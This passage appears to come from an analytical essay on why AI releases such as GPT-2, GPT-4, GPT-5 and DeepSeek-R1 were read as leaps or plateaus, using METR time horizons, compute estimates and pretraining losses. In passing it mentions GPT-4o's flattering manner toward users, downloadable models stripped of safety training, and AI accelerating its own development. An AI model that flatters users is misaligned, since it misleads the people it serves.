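Cost may have mattered too. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, said the company mainly aimed for usefulness and "mass accessibility/affordability" with GPT-5. Epoch AI was unsure how much this affected the model's size, because OpenAI could have trained a large model and then taught a smaller, cheaper one to imitate it. If a developer holds back performance to cut the price, the shortfall is weak evidence of how well its next expensive model will perform.

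For Anthropic's models, outside estimates of compute were too high. Kaplan wrote that most Claude models released in 2026, including some that advanced the frontier, used fewer than 10^26 operations. According to *backslashN's Shortform* (backslashN, 2026), co-founder Sam McCandlish clarified that this count includes reinforcement learning. In the same discussion, the commenter Vladimir Nesov revised an earlier guess of 3 × 10^26 for the initial training of the Opus 4 models. Nesov also noted that, because Kaplan wrote "most", the largest models, Fable and Mythos, could still exceed 10^26.

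An outsider whose estimate of a model's training compute may be several times too high cannot confidently attribute a surprising result to an unusually large training run. Even accurate compute figures would explain only part of the surprise. Epoch AI found that most leading models in the two and a half years after GPT-4 used less than three times its training compute, although the largest training runs were growing fivefold a year.

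The final training run is also a small part of the work behind a model. Epoch AI reported that most of OpenAI's compute in 2024 went to experiments, and estimated that the company's spending on research compute rose from about $5 billion that year to $9 billion in 2025. GPT-5 may therefore have cost more to develop than GPT-4.5, even though its final run was smaller.

### Gemini 4 Argon and catching up

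Google's Gemini 4 Argon brought the company level with the frontier without advancing it, though it looked like a leap over Google's earlier models. Artificial Analysis' *Gemini 4 Argon* (2026) gave it 53 points on the firm's intelligence index, the same as GPT-6 Astra. That was 23 points more than Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview, which had come out over seven months earlier, but only 12 more than Gemini 3.8 Flash, a more recent model from Google's cheaper line.

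In Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026), Google DeepMind examined whether AI had sped up its research and found no significant acceleration of the process as a whole. DeepMind's internal capability index had risen at a steady rate, and the company attributed Argon's above-trend score to more compute and organisational investment. About 88% of code changes still needed a human to steer or contribute.

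Some outside evidence fits this account. According to the forecasting company FutureSearch, Google's parent, Alphabet, said in July 2026 that its most ambitious pretraining run so far, for Gemini 4, was under way. The research firm SemiAnalysis had criticised Google for selling enormous amounts of computing power to Gemini's competitors on long contracts. Those sales could help explain why Gemini had fallen behind.

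If Google's explanation is right, the next Gemini model should not gain another 23 points unless the company increases its investment by as much again. Outsiders cannot check the internal index, though, and Google's account soon became less clear. In a November interview covered by *The News International*, Koray Kavukcuoglu of Google DeepMind said AI's help in building its successors was a major factor in the lab's recent gains. That factor could continue to produce gains, because each better model might speed up work on the next.

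One company catching up can also look like the whole frontier speeding up. In *nostalgebraist's Shortform*, nostalgebraist argues that the frontier's acceleration in 2024 came from OpenAI. Anthropic's ECI scores began to rise about twice as fast only in late 2025, and it then took the lead. In this account each company sped up once, perhaps because each adopted large-scale reasoning training at a different time. A forecaster who counted two accelerations of the frontier would expect growth at four times the original rate, even though each company had only doubled its own rate.

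The data for single companies are sparse, and a shared method is only one possible explanation. Still, that possibility is a reason to plot each developer separately before concluding that the industry has accelerated.

### Unreleased models and finishing dates

The best public models lag behind what developers have already built. 机器之心 reports that Anthropic's best internal model in November 2026 scored 186.3 on the AECI, 6.9 points above Fable 5.2. That is a bigger gap than the 4.8 points between Fable 5.1 and Fable 5.2. OpenAI also had a stronger internal model, with a loss of 0.732 versus 0.761 for GPT-6.2 Astra. The difference equals just over two months of progress at the rate OpenAI's loss was falling in 2026.

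A constant lag between finishing a model and releasing it makes every release look late without changing the slope of the trend, but a varying lag makes some releases look surprisingly strong or weak when only their timing was unusual. With the frontier time horizon doubling every 3.6 months, the trend line rises to 1.8 times its earlier value while a finished model waits three months for release. Late in November, Anthropic announced that it would postpone pretraining its next frontier model by at least six weeks to work on security and alignment. If that model comes out below the trend, the delay will be one possible reason, and a shortfall caused by the delay would not show whether progress had become harder.

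Even a public model can have separate announcement and release dates. *Gemini 4 Argon* (Kavukcuoglu, 2026) announced that model on 30 September, and Google made it generally available on 13 October. A two-week gap hardly matters, but OpenAI announced o3 about four months before releasing it. On METR's trend, where the time horizon doubles every seven months, a four-month difference changes the expected horizon by a factor of 1.5. If the announced version was as capable as the released one, o3 was even further above the trend than it appears when plotted by release date.

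Neither date shows when the developer finished training. Companies have commercial reasons to keep such details private. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, records that Pachocki acknowledged that publishing OpenAI's losses would show competitors more clearly where it stood. Anthropic likewise redacted much of the evidence in METR's October assessment. Outsiders can therefore rule out some explanations, such as a jump that appears on only one benchmark, but often cannot tell a larger run from a better method or an earlier finishing date.

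### Evidence of a real change of pace

Cotra, Denain and Cunningham fitted two straight lines to OpenAI's pretraining losses and found a break in February 2026. Loss fell by about 0.022 a year before the break and about 0.156 a year afterwards, seven times as fast. The faster fall continued across several models, so a single lucky result or unusually large run is a poor explanation for it.

But the test used only OpenAI's own code. Raschka mentions that developers adjust the share of code in the training data, and a larger share could reduce this loss without improving the model as much at other tasks.

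Anthropic's record shows a smaller change. In figures from 机器之心, loss fell by 0.034 in the 23 months from Claude 1 to Claude 3.7 Sonnet, and by 0.029 in the next 14 months, to Claude Mythos Preview in April 2026. The second rate is about 1.4 times the first. From Mythos Preview to the November internal model, loss fell about 2.4 times as fast as in the first period, although this comparison mixes public and unreleased models.

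Overall scores did not speed up sevenfold either. 机器之心 cites METR's finding that the ECI had accelerated far less than OpenAI's loss, so the relation between the two had changed. The losses are good evidence that pretraining improved faster in 2026, especially at OpenAI, but a poor basis for estimating how much faster overall capability grew, for the same reason that GPT-4.5's loss could not be used to predict its score.

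## GPT-5 and other releases read as a slowdown

In November 2024, The Information reported that OpenAI's next large model, code-named Orion, improved on GPT-4 by less than GPT-4 had improved on GPT-3. Bloomberg described similar trouble at Google and Anthropic, and commentators concluded that AI progress had stalled. Orion disappointed many people when OpenAI released it as GPT-4.5 in February 2025.

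By then OpenAI had demonstrated o3, in December 2024. The forecaster Peter Wildeford recalls in *GPT-5* that o3's results far exceeded expectations. According to Obsolete's *No, AI Progress is Not Grinding to a Halt*, o3 raised the records on some of the hardest mathematics, programming and science tests by more than ten percentage points, months after o1 had done the same. The press reports were about larger pretraining runs, while the new gains came from training models to reason. Talk of a wall returned with GPT-5 in August 2025.

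### What people expected of GPT-5

The name GPT-5 raised expectations because its predecessors had each astonished people, GPT-2 by writing coherent paragraphs, GPT-3 by being useful, and GPT-4 by passing a bar exam. Wildeford repeats a rumour that OpenAI had considered giving the name to GPT-4.5, o1 and o3, but decided each time that the model fell short. Sam Altman raised expectations further by saying that the new model scared him and comparing it to a PhD adviser on any topic.

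Many people also assumed that GPT-5 would be far larger than its predecessors. Wildeford thought this unlikely, because a model with ten times GPT-4.5's computing power would need hardware that OpenAI did not expect to have until the end of the year.

Forecasters who made numerical predictions were more restrained. A few weeks before the launch, one extended the faster trend of 2024 and 2025 to predict a median time horizon of 2.75 hours. Wildeford's own model predicted 2.9 hours, with a 90% interval from 1.4 to 4.4 hours.

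### The launch and the headlines

OpenAI released GPT-5 on 7 August 2025. It combined a fast model for most questions, a slower reasoning model for hard ones, and a router that chose between them. Interconnects' *GPT-5 and the arc of progress* describes mislabelled charts and buggy live demonstrations in the launch presentation. OpenAI also withdrew its older models without warning, but brought GPT-4o back after loud complaints from users who missed its flattering manner.

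Mowshowitz adds in *GPT-5* that the router was broken at first, so people with hard questions could get answers from the weaker model without knowing it. Wildeford believed that free accounts did not include extended reasoning and estimated that 98% of ChatGPT's users paid nothing. If so, most people who tried GPT-5 never used the version that set records.

Within a day of GPT-5's release, some researchers said progress was slowing. "We are seeing the plateau: just scaling up is coming to an end," wrote François Fleuret of Meta. Gary Marcus, a longtime critic of the industry's reliance on scale, wrote, "We have reached a point of diminishing returns." Transformer, which collected these reactions, noted that GPT-5 scored about the same as o3 on several coding tests and well below xAI's Grok 4 on ARC-AGI-2, a set of puzzles that are easy for people.

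Press coverage over the following weeks also raised the possibility of a slowdown. New Scientist wrote in a headline that GPT-5's "modest gains suggest AI progress is slowing down". The New Yorker asked, "What if A.I. Doesn't Get Much Better Than This?", and the Financial Times asked whether AI was "hitting a wall".

The Financial Times article quoted Miles Brundage, OpenAI's former head of policy research, as saying it made sense for people to focus on applications over abstract ideas like AGI. The newspaper initially left out his next sentence, which warned that the technology was still advancing very rapidly, and restored it after he objected. The article also quoted Altman as saying that chatbots were "not going to get much better". Altman had said too that AI models were "still getting better at a rapid rate", and Mowshowitz took the chatbot remark to be about casual conversation, where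 little room for improvement remained.

### The reaction in Washington

On Saturday 9 August, David Sacks, the White House special adviser for AI and crypto, wrote on X that the "Doomer narratives were wrong". He said those narratives had predicted that one leading model would improve itself, leave its rivals behind and quickly become superintelligent. Instead, he wrote, the leading models were "clustering around similar performance benchmarks". He also wrote that "apocalyptic predictions of job loss are as overhyped as AGI itself".

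Sacks's argument was mainly about competition. Marginal Revolution's *David Sacks is correct* (2025) reproduces his text, in which he grants that models were showing "strong improvement". Axios' *David Sacks' "Goldilocks" scenario* (2025) quotes his further qualification that the race was "highly dynamic so this could change". His case depended on five American companies staying close together, which they could do whether they were all advancing quickly or not advancing at all.

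Sriram Krishnan, a White House adviser on AI, called the idea of imminent AGI "a distraction and harmful and now effectively proven wrong". Dave Kasten, who works on AI safety policy in Washington, reported that people who barely used AI were asking what would happen "now that GPT-5 is a failure". Kasten did not share their view.

It is harder to show that the disappointment changed any policy. Obsolete points out that President Trump decided to let Nvidia sell H20 chips to China shortly after Sacks's post. The Financial Times cited analysts who said Washington had turned to promoting American chips and models "with AGI no longer considered a risk".

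Mowshowitz replied that the administration had adopted these priorities months earlier, and that GPT-5 was only its newest talking point. The order of events supports this. On 8 August, the day before Sacks's post, Transformer reported that a backlog of licence applications was already holding up H20 shipments to China. GPT-5 may still have made such decisions easier to defend. Transformer's *GPT-5's botched launch has serious consequences* predicted that the launch would make preparing for much more powerful AI seem less urgent, an effect that would be difficult to measure.

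### What the measurements showed

METR published its result within a day of GPT-5's launch because OpenAI had given it early access. It measured GPT-5's time horizon at 2 hours 17 minutes, with a 95% interval of 1 to 4.5 hours. That was a record, 25% longer than the time horizon of Grok 4, which had come out four weeks earlier.

The result was 17% below the forecast of 2.75 hours and 21% below Wildeford's forecast. These gaps equal a quarter and a third of a doubling, or five to seven weeks of progress at the pace Greenblatt estimated for 2025, and the measurement error was several times larger.

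Beth Barnes, METR's chief executive, called GPT-5 "somewhat above-trend", while the forecasters found it slightly low, because they were comparing it with different trends. GPT-5 was above METR's original seven-month trend and a little below the faster recent one. It did not look like a plateau on either.

Epoch AI's comparison of GPT generations also found no break in the trend. GPT-5's time horizon was 25 times GPT-4's, and GPT-4's was 36 times GPT-3's. Epoch AI supplemented this with scores on benchmarks that were widely cited in each period and that the older model had struggled with. Choosing benchmarks this way makes large gains likely for both generations, so the scores are more useful as examples of progress than as measurements of it. For some tests, Epoch AI could find scores only for later, improved versions of GPT-4, which would make GPT-5's gain look smaller than it was.

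New Scientist's contrary conclusion depended on older tests. When Obsolete asked which benchmarks showed a smaller improvement, Alex Wilkins, who wrote the article, named MMLU and HumanEval. On MMLU, GPT-4 had raised the score from 44% to 86%, which left GPT-5 at most 14 points to gain. On HumanEval, GPT-3 solved none of the problems, GPT-4 solved 67% and GPT-5 solved 93.4%. GPT-5 gained fewer points than GPT-4 had, but it cut the failure rate by a factor of five, from 33% to 6.6%, while GPT-4 had cut it by a factor of three.

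Harder tests left more room. On the programming benchmark SWE-bench Verified, GPT-4 Turbo solved 2.8% of problems in late 2023 and GPT-5 solved 65%.

### Why o3 and GPT-4 gave different impressions

Most people compared GPT-5 with the best models they already had, most naturally o3, which OpenAI had released less than four months earlier. METR had estimated o3's time horizon at 1 hour 32 minutes. The table shows each gain and the pace it implies.

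| Comparison | Time between releases | Gain in time horizon | Implied doubling time |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 to GPT-5 | 29 months | 25-fold | 6.2 months |
| GPT-4 to o3 | 25 months | 17-fold | 6.1 months |
| o3 to GPT-5 | Under 4 months | 1.5-fold | 6.5 months |

GPT-5's 50% gain over o3 looks small beside its 25-fold gain over GPT-4, but the pace of improvement is almost the same over both periods. OpenAI had already released most of the progress since GPT-4 under other names. If it had called o3 "GPT-5", the model with that name would have shown a 17-fold gain over GPT-4. The doubling time from o3 to GPT-5 is estimated from only two points and could easily be wrong by a lot, but it doesn't support the idea of a slowdown.

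When GPT-4 appeared, people compared it with much older technology. The model they knew from ChatGPT was GPT-3.5, which had a time horizon of 36 seconds by METR's measurement, and GPT-4's was about nine times as long. Obsolete argues that a similar shock is unlikely now because competitors release improved models almost every month.

Dean Ball, an AI policy analyst, wrote that the jump from GPT-4 Turbo in April 2024 to o3 in April 2025 was bigger than the one from GPT-3 to GPT-4. METR's figures give this some support. From the GPT-4 Turbo version of November 2023 to o3, the horizon grew 11-fold on the original tasks and 34-fold on the enlarged suite. The second figure nearly matches the 36-fold gain from GPT-3 to GPT-4, which took almost three years.

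Brundage argued that AI improves steadily at any given cost, but that someone who follows only the quick, cheap models sees slower progress than someone who follows the expensive reasoning models. Older models could also already answer many everyday questions satisfactorily, so a person who asks only such questions will not notice the difference between a good model and a much better one.

The choice of baseline also affects safety decisions. In the same week as GPT-5, OpenAI released models that anyone could download and strip of their safety training. The company concluded that they might add slightly to biological risk but did not significantly advance the frontier. Obsolete objected that a series of such small additions could end with a model able to guide someone through starting a pandemic. Comparing each model only with the previous release would show little change at each step.

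### Where the sceptics had a point

GPT-5 fell well short of the fastest forecasts. One of these was the eight-hour scenario, and Greenblatt lowered his odds of early research automation when it did not happen. Critics also pointed to the steepest curve published with *AI 2027*, which predicted that models would complete four-hour tasks at an 80% success rate by the end of 2025. GPT-5's time horizon at that success rate was 25 minutes, so the longest horizon among models would have had to double every six or seven weeks to catch up. The forecasters replied that the curve was a simplified version of their model and that GPT-5 did not strongly contradict the full version, but they agreed that progress was slower than in the *AI 2027* scenario.

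Wildeford thought the December demonstration of o3 had raised the possibility that reasoning training would produce extremely rapid progress throughout 2025. "If ultrafast scaling was true, GPT-5 should have leapt," Wildeford wrote. Interconnects likewise judged that progress was healthy but the arguments for an exponential take-off were now "very strained". These were reasonable conclusions about growth that people had expected within months. They could hold without a plateau, and neither source inferred one.

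The sceptics were also right that GPT-5 was not the giant step in scale that its name implied, but this weakens part of their case. Marcus told the Financial Times that GPT-5 had been the central icon of the scaling approach and that it "didn't work", but a model trained without a large scale-up cannot show that large scale-ups have stopped working. Brundage complained that many commentators had wrongly assumed that the underlying model was much larger.

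Wildeford found it harder to explain why OpenAI, which already had the very large GPT-4.5, apparently chose not to build GPT-5 on it. Either the company wanted speed, or the larger model had not helped enough to justify its cost. Altman blamed a shortage of chips, saying OpenAI could have made another giant model but could not have served it to everyone who wanted it.

There was also good evidence that benchmark scores exaggerated how useful the models were. In one METR experiment, programmers worked more slowly with AI tools but believed they were working faster. In another, AI-written code that passed automated tests still needed a lot of work before anyone could use it. METR's two-hour tasks are those a new employee or freelancer could do in two hours, and an experienced colleague could do more in that time.

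Later research supports the sceptics on another point. Much of GPT-5's gain over GPT-4 was at task lengths between two and 30 minutes, where Nguyen and Fithian found that longer tasks are hardly more difficult for AI. If we count only growth outside that range, GPT-4 improved on GPT-3 about 13-fold, while GPT-5 improved on GPT-4 only about fivefold, or sevenfold with METR's revised figure for GPT-5. People who felt that GPT-5 was a smaller step than GPT-4 may therefore have been right, although nobody had this analysis in 2025, and progress was still far from stopping.

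### The next sixteen months

For a while, events seemed to favour the sceptics.

| Release | 50% time horizon |
|---|---|
| GPT-5, August 2025 | 2 h 17 min |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5, September 2025 | 1 h 53 min |
| GPT-5.1-Codex-Max, November 2025 | 2 h 42 min |
| Claude Opus 4.5, November 2025 | 4 h 49 min |
| Claude Opus 4.6, February 2026 | about 12 h |
| Claude Mythos Preview, April 2026 | 16 h or more |
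| Best public models, November 2026 (new, harder tasks) | up to 27 h |

Anthropic's Sonnet 4.5 did not beat GPT-5's time horizon, and OpenAI's successor, GPT-5.1-Codex-Max, beat it by only 18% after three and a half months. An analyst using only the two OpenAI models would have calculated a doubling time of 14 months, twice the historical one. METR still called GPT-5.1-Codex-Max's result on-trend and gave it an interval from 75 to 350 minutes. Anthropic released Opus 4.5 five days after GPT-5.1-Codex-Max.

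The claim of a plateau proved wrong. Kinniment and colleagues' 27-hour horizon is about 12 times GPT-5's original horizon, or eight times its revised one, though both comparisons are rough because the tasks were harder. In November 2026, AI also helped to prove the Riemann hypothesis, a conjecture about prime numbers that had been open since 1859. Kahn (2026) reports in *OpenAI chief scientist thinks ‘perplexity’ might be the key* that the proof, together with evidence that AI was speeding up AI research, had spooked many people in the industry.

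People who rejected the idea of a plateau also underestimated progress. In October 2025, traders on the play-money forecasting site Manifold were betting on the question *Best AI time horizon by August 2026, per METR?* They gave a 35% chance to a record below eight hours, which corresponds to a doubling time of seven months or longer, and only a 22% chance to 16 hours or more. METR published a result in that top range in May 2026, almost four months before the deadline, though the measurement was unreliable.

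Interconnects had expected benchmark progress to continue, but "a bit more slowly", over the next six to 18 months. Progress sped up instead. METR, Epoch AI and Wildeford were right that GPT-5 fitted the existing trend, but progress in 2026 was faster than that trend predicted.

Sacks's observation about clustering still holds, as Gemini 4 Argon's tie with GPT-6 Astra illustrates. The dismissal of self-improvement has held up less well. In its October assessment, METR attributed most of Anthropic's recent acceleration to AI. Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, stresses that METR saw no bottleneck that would prevent further acceleration. The scenario Sacks described has not happened, since no company has pulled far ahead of its rivals, but there is now evidence for one of its main elements, AI that speeds up the development of better AI.

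Krishnan's claim was the weakest of the officials' statements, because one release fell far short of justifying the word "proven." GPT-5 was evidence against AGI arriving within a few months, but it provided very little evidence about 2027 or 2028, the years to which many forecasters had assigned much of their probability.

The doubts about explosive growth remained justified through 2025. Even in February 2026, Opus 4.6 had an 80% time horizon of about 70 minutes, far below the four hours on the steepest *AI 2027* curve. Growth sped up afterwards. Wildeford had written that GPT-5 could "rule out" rapid progress from reasoning training. That claim was too strong, because one disappointing model could only make such progress less likely.

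The sceptics have been most accurate about usefulness. Wright (2026), in *Sam Altman Admits It's Going to Take a Long Time*, quotes Altman's concession that changing people's behaviour "is much harder than the tech nerds realize". METR's November tests found that models were still worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. Sayash Kapoor, a computer scientist, told the Financial Times in 2025 that AI companies were turning to products. According to Newsroom America, he later told reporters that weakness on open-ended work did not surprise him. Naam calculated that, for the same models, benchmark-based horizons at 80% success were 33 times as long as OpenAI's estimate for its internal work. Benchmarks exaggerated usefulness in both 2025 and 2026, but benchmark scores and the models' real abilities both improved considerably over that time.

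### What a careful reader could have known

Evidence against a plateau was available almost immediately. Transformer's editor called GPT-5 a "surprisingly incremental release" on launch day, but the next day withdrew the implied judgment that AI progress was slowing, citing METR's measurement and an OpenAI researcher's statement that GPT-5 was not a hundredfold scale-up.

GPT-5's price was also public. By Obsolete's figures, processing a million tokens cost $3.44 with GPT-5, compared with $37.50 with GPT-4, which strongly suggested that OpenAI had built GPT-5 for wide use. In July, an unreleased OpenAI model had reached gold-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad, so GPT-5 was not the best the company could do.

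A reader could not have known that progress was about to accelerate. METR's interval for GPT-5 included both o3's horizon and almost twice GPT-5's estimated horizon, and the next two notable releases added little. No one could tell, either, how far gains in programming and mathematics would carry over to work that a computer cannot check. Wildeford raised this problem in August 2025, and METR was still investigating it in November 2026.

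The evidence at the time supported a modestly lower chance of explosive growth in the coming months, but no change in the estimated pace of progress. Wildeford left the median date for AGI at 2033. A reader of the post replied that an on-trend result should still narrow a forecaster's range of plausible dates around the average.

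## GPT-2, DeepSeek-R1 and other releases read as a leap

GPT-5 disappointed people who had expected a leap, but many people saw GPT-2, GPT-4 and DeepSeek-R1 as leaps when they came out. OpenAI withheld the full GPT-2 from the public, prominent researchers called for a halt to training after GPT-4, and investors' selling cut Nvidia's market value by a record amount after R1. Later measurements put GPT-4 close to the trend line and R1 some months behind the frontier. GPT-2 is harder to place because METR's record begins with it.

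### GPT-2 and its staged release

In February 2019 OpenAI announced GPT-2, a text generator that could continue almost any opening for several paragraphs. It had 1.5 billion parameters, more than ten times as many as its predecessor, and had learned to predict the next word by training on 8 million web pages. OpenAI's *Better language models and their implications* (2019) reports that GPT-2 set records on several language tests without specific training for them, though people still did far better. On LAMBADA, a test of predicting the last word of a passage, GPT-2 scored 63%, the previous record was 59%, and people scored over 95%. Users generally needed a few tries to get a good passage, and GPT-2 sometimes described impossible events, such as fires burning under water.

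OpenAI at first released only a small version of GPT-2 because it worried that people would use the full model to write misleading news articles, impersonate others online and automate abuse, spam and phishing. It called the decision an experiment and acknowledged that other researchers could reproduce its results. Over the next nine months it released the larger versions one at a time, while outside partners studied how people might misuse them.

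The announcement alarmed newspapers and annoyed many researchers. Howard (2019) reports in *Some thoughts on zero-day threats in AI, and OpenAI’s GPT-2* that academics who worked on language mostly reacted badly, complaining that the model was nothing special and that OpenAI was withholding it for publicity. Anima Anandkumar, Nvidia's director of machine learning research, told VentureBeat that secrecy would hurt researchers with few resources and do little to stop malicious copying. According to CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, people in AI policy were mostly pleased. They wanted researchers to develop norms for publishing work that others could misuse, even if GPT-2 itself was not very risky.

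*OpenAI Trains Language Model, Mass Hysteria Ensues* (Lipton, 2019) called GPT-2 good work but a step "along the path that the entire community is already on", which any of dozens of laboratories might have taken within a month or two. Lipton agreed that convincing machine-written text posed some risk to society, and had thought so since training a program in 2015 to imitate individual product reviewers. But Lipton saw nothing to gain from withholding one model if everyone was on the same path.

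Other laboratories followed quickly. By May, researchers at the University of Washington and the Allen Institute had built a similar model called GROVER, although they too kept the largest versions private. By the time OpenAI released the full GPT-2 in November, others had published larger models. CSET also describes how Connor Leahy, an independent researcher, announced a copy of GPT-2 and planned to publish it in defiance of OpenAI, but decided against it after talking to the company and other researchers.

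OpenAI's worry was also based on a trend. Jack Clark, who helped write the announcement, said in 2024 that OpenAI had trained GPT-2 in several sizes and found that its abilities rose with size. Staff were therefore thinking about the successors they could build by making it larger. Lipton and OpenAI agreed that GPT-2 was part of a continuing trend, but disagreed about whether it was worth practising a precaution that could not prevent the next model.

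*Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (Kwa, West and colleagues, 2025) puts GPT-2's time horizon at two seconds. Nobody can calculate how far GPT-2 was above or below METR's trend line, because the record has no earlier model to compare it with.

### Was the worry about GPT-2 wrong or early?

In its November 2019 report, OpenAI wrote that it had found "no strong evidence of misuse so far". It had seen people discuss using GPT-2 for spam and phishing, but had found no cases of it. Its partners had shown that misuse was possible. An extremism research team at the Middlebury Institute trained versions of GPT-2 to write propaganda for four ideologies, including white supremacy and jihadist Islamism. OpenAI also built a detector that caught about 95% of the full model's text, but considered that rate too low to rely on the detector alone.

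The nine months without known misuse were a weak test, because the public did not have the full model then. OpenAI also relied on a survey in which people rated the credibility of GPT-2's writing out of ten. The full model scored 6.91, the next largest 6.72 and the medium one 6.07. The small increase between the two largest models made OpenAI more willing to release the full one, but the increase from the medium model to the full one was more than four times as large. Obsolete's objection to OpenAI's downloadable models in 2025 was that small steps add up, which also applies here.

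Five years later, Clark concluded that every misuse on OpenAI's list had happened, but mostly with much better models, much later and with less serious effects than the company had expected. OpenAI had imagined attackers as skilled as its own staff, but misuse spread once products such as ChatGPT made the technology easy to use. The most disruptive use, mass-producing low-grade content for money, was not on OpenAI's list. Spam took even longer to change. In April 2025, by a conservative estimate, language models wrote at least 51% of spam emails in a large collection, but only about 14% of attempts at business email fraud.

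The worry was therefore early and, at least until 2024, exaggerated. Kwa and colleagues estimated that the frontier time horizon had doubled every 207 days since 2019. At that rate, it would have reached about 22 minutes when Clark wrote in June 2024, roughly 650 times GPT-2's. Tests of GPT-2 could show that its writing was convincing, but they were a poor guide to when much stronger models would arrive or how people would use them.

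Clark also doubted that withholding GPT-2 had achieved much. It may even have encouraged people to replicate the model to prove OpenAI wrong. Training GPT-2 cost $50,000 in 2019, by an outside estimate, and $250 five years later, by Clark's rough calculation. The cost therefore halved about every eight months. A developer can delay access to a model by withholding it, but other people will soon be able to afford to train a similar one.

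### GPT-4 and the call for a pause

OpenAI released GPT-4 on 14 March 2023. In *Pause Giant AI Experiments* (2023), a Future of Life Institute open letter dated 22 March, the signatories asked all AI laboratories to stop training systems more powerful than GPT-4 for at least six months. They wanted the pause to be public and verifiable, and asked governments to impose a moratorium if the laboratories would not agree quickly. Elon Musk and the historian Yuval Noah Harari signed it, as did Yoshua Bengio, according to Mila's *Yoshua Bengio joins hundreds of signatories in open letter*. The institute stressed in *FAQs about FLI's Open Letter Calling for a Pause* (2023) that it was not asking for a ban on all AI research or on products already in use.

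In hindsight, GPT-4 was an ordinary point on the trend. A line that starts at GPT-2's two seconds and doubles every 207 days reaches 4.9 minutes on GPT-4's release date. METR originally measured GPT-4 at 5.4 minutes, about a month ahead of that line, and later retested it at 3.5 minutes, below the line. This comparison is partly circular because GPT-4 was among the models used to estimate the 207 days. Nobody could have made the comparison in 2023, because METR first published the trend in 2025.

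GPT-3.5 was not new when ChatGPT launched at the end of November 2022 and made it famous. People who knew AI only through ChatGPT saw a ninefold gain in time horizon in three and a half months, or a doubling time of about a month, though the real pace was far slower. Their last impression of AI was a poor baseline because it depended on when they had started paying attention.

Someone who had not noticed the trend could still reasonably change their mind a lot, because GPT-4 was good evidence that AI had been improving fast for years. They would have been wrong to attribute all of that progress to the previous few months and expect another ninefold gain by July. A researcher who already expected a model like GPT-4 in 2023 had much less reason to change their forecast.

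The letter calling for a pause combined both kinds of reasoning. Its signatories objected to an "out-of-control race" among laboratories over recent months, which is a concern about direction and speed. But they used one release, GPT-4, as the limit for the pause. That limit made the request easy to understand but gave no particular reason to think that danger began just above GPT-4.

Longterm Wiki's *Pause Giant AI Experiments* credits the letter with renewed urgency among governments, but notes that companies kept accelerating instead of pausing and invested heavily in infrastructure. Governments held AI safety summits at Bletchley Park and in Seoul. By June 2024, Clark was hearing proposals for developer licences, restrictions on large open models and a temporary worldwide halt. ChatGPT was already drawing attention to AI before GPT-4 appeared, so it is hard to say how much of this interest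 was due to one model.

Clark worried that people were repeating the 2019 error of using confident predictions about future models to justify strict current rules. The trend could not settle that argument. At the 207-day doubling rate, a six-month pause followed by normal growth would have left the frontier time horizon, at any later date, a little over half as long as it would have been without the pause. The pause's value would have depended on what developers and governments did with the time. But the signatories were right to expect much stronger systems. By November 2026, the best public models had time horizons roughly 300 times GPT-4's original one, on harder tasks.

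### DeepSeek-R1 and the fall in Nvidia's shares

DeepSeek released V3, a pretrained model, in December 2024 and R1, a reasoning model built on it, in January 2025. On 27 January, Nvidia's shares fell 17%. The fall erased $589 billion from the company's value, the largest one-day loss in US stock market history and more than twice the previous record of about $279 billion, according to The Edge Singapore. Fortune (2025) reported drops at other companies that make chips or chipmaking equipment, including over 19% at Broadcom, more than 15% at TSMC and nearly 8% at ASML.

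Investors feared that developers would need far fewer chips if a Chinese start-up could build a leading model for under $6 million. The figure, $5.58 million, was DeepSeek's cost for the training run that produced V3. PYMNTS's *Anthropic CEO Dario Amodei* reports that Bank of America analysts called it misleading because it left out research, experiments and data, among other costs. According to an unconfirmed report, DeepSeek had 50,000 of Nvidia's Hopper chips, worth around $1 billion, though it would have used them for much more than one model. Even so, repeating DeepSeek's work from the beginning would have required far more than $6 million.

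In *On DeepSeek and Export Controls*, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, argued that DeepSeek-V3 was an expected point on an existing curve of falling costs. He guessed that the cost of training a model of a given quality fell about fourfold a year, so matching the American models developed a year earlier should have cost a third to a quarter as much. He judged V3 to be worse than those models by about a factor of two in cost, so an on-trend V3 would have cost about an eighth as much as they did.

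Claude 3.5 Sonnet, one of the American models in the comparison, cost a few tens of millions of dollars to train. If it cost $30 million, an on-trend V3 would have cost about $3.75 million, less than DeepSeek spent. If Sonnet cost $45 million, V3 was almost exactly on trend.

But the result depends on the assumed rate. In 2020 Amodei's team estimated that better algorithms cut costs by only 1.68-fold a year. At that rate V3 should have been about 3.4 times cheaper than Sonnet. On the $30 million assumption it was 5.4 times cheaper, well ahead of the trend. The faster rate is more plausible because the older estimate left out hardware improvements, and Amodei thought algorithmic progress had sped up. The price of using a model also fell about tenfold in the 15 months between GPT-4 and Claude 3.5 Sonnet, which was the better model. But prices can also fall for commercial reasons, so they are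 only indirect evidence about training costs.

Amodei ran one of DeepSeek's competitors and was campaigning for stricter limits on chip sales to China, which is a reason to look for independent evidence. METR, which had no affiliation with DeepSeek, reported in *DeepSeek-V3 Evaluation Results* (2025) that V3 was about as good at working autonomously as the original Claude 3.5 Sonnet, from June 2024, and worse than o1. METR's *DeepSeek-R1 Evaluation Results* (2025) placed R1 slightly above o1-preview on 76 similar tasks, roughly at the frontier of September 2024. On machine learning research, R1 was comparable to GPT-4o and worse than all the other frontier models. METR concluded that the best downloadable models performed like the leading models of seven months earlier but were 5 to 28 times cheaper to use.

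R1 thus changed prices a lot but capability only a little. DeepSeek's main engineering advances were in V3, which came out about a month before Nvidia's shares fell sharply. Amodei suspected that R1 drew so much attention partly because it was the first model to show users its reasoning, which OpenAI's o1 kept hidden. Showing the reasoning was an interface choice and did not make the model more capable.

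A lower price can still affect risk, because when a model is cheap and anyone can download it, more people can use abilities that a few companies previously controlled. METR found no significant evidence that either DeepSeek model had dangerous autonomous abilities beyond those of existing models, so the main change was in access.

Investors' inference about chips was weaker. Amodei argued that companies use their savings to train better models, because a more capable model is worth so much to them. OpenAI's spending on research compute grew from 2024 to 2025, which fits that prediction.

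### What R1 implied about export controls

R1 also raised doubts about US restrictions on selling advanced chips to China. If a Chinese company could come close to American models, perhaps the restrictions had failed or chips mattered less than supporters of the restrictions thought.

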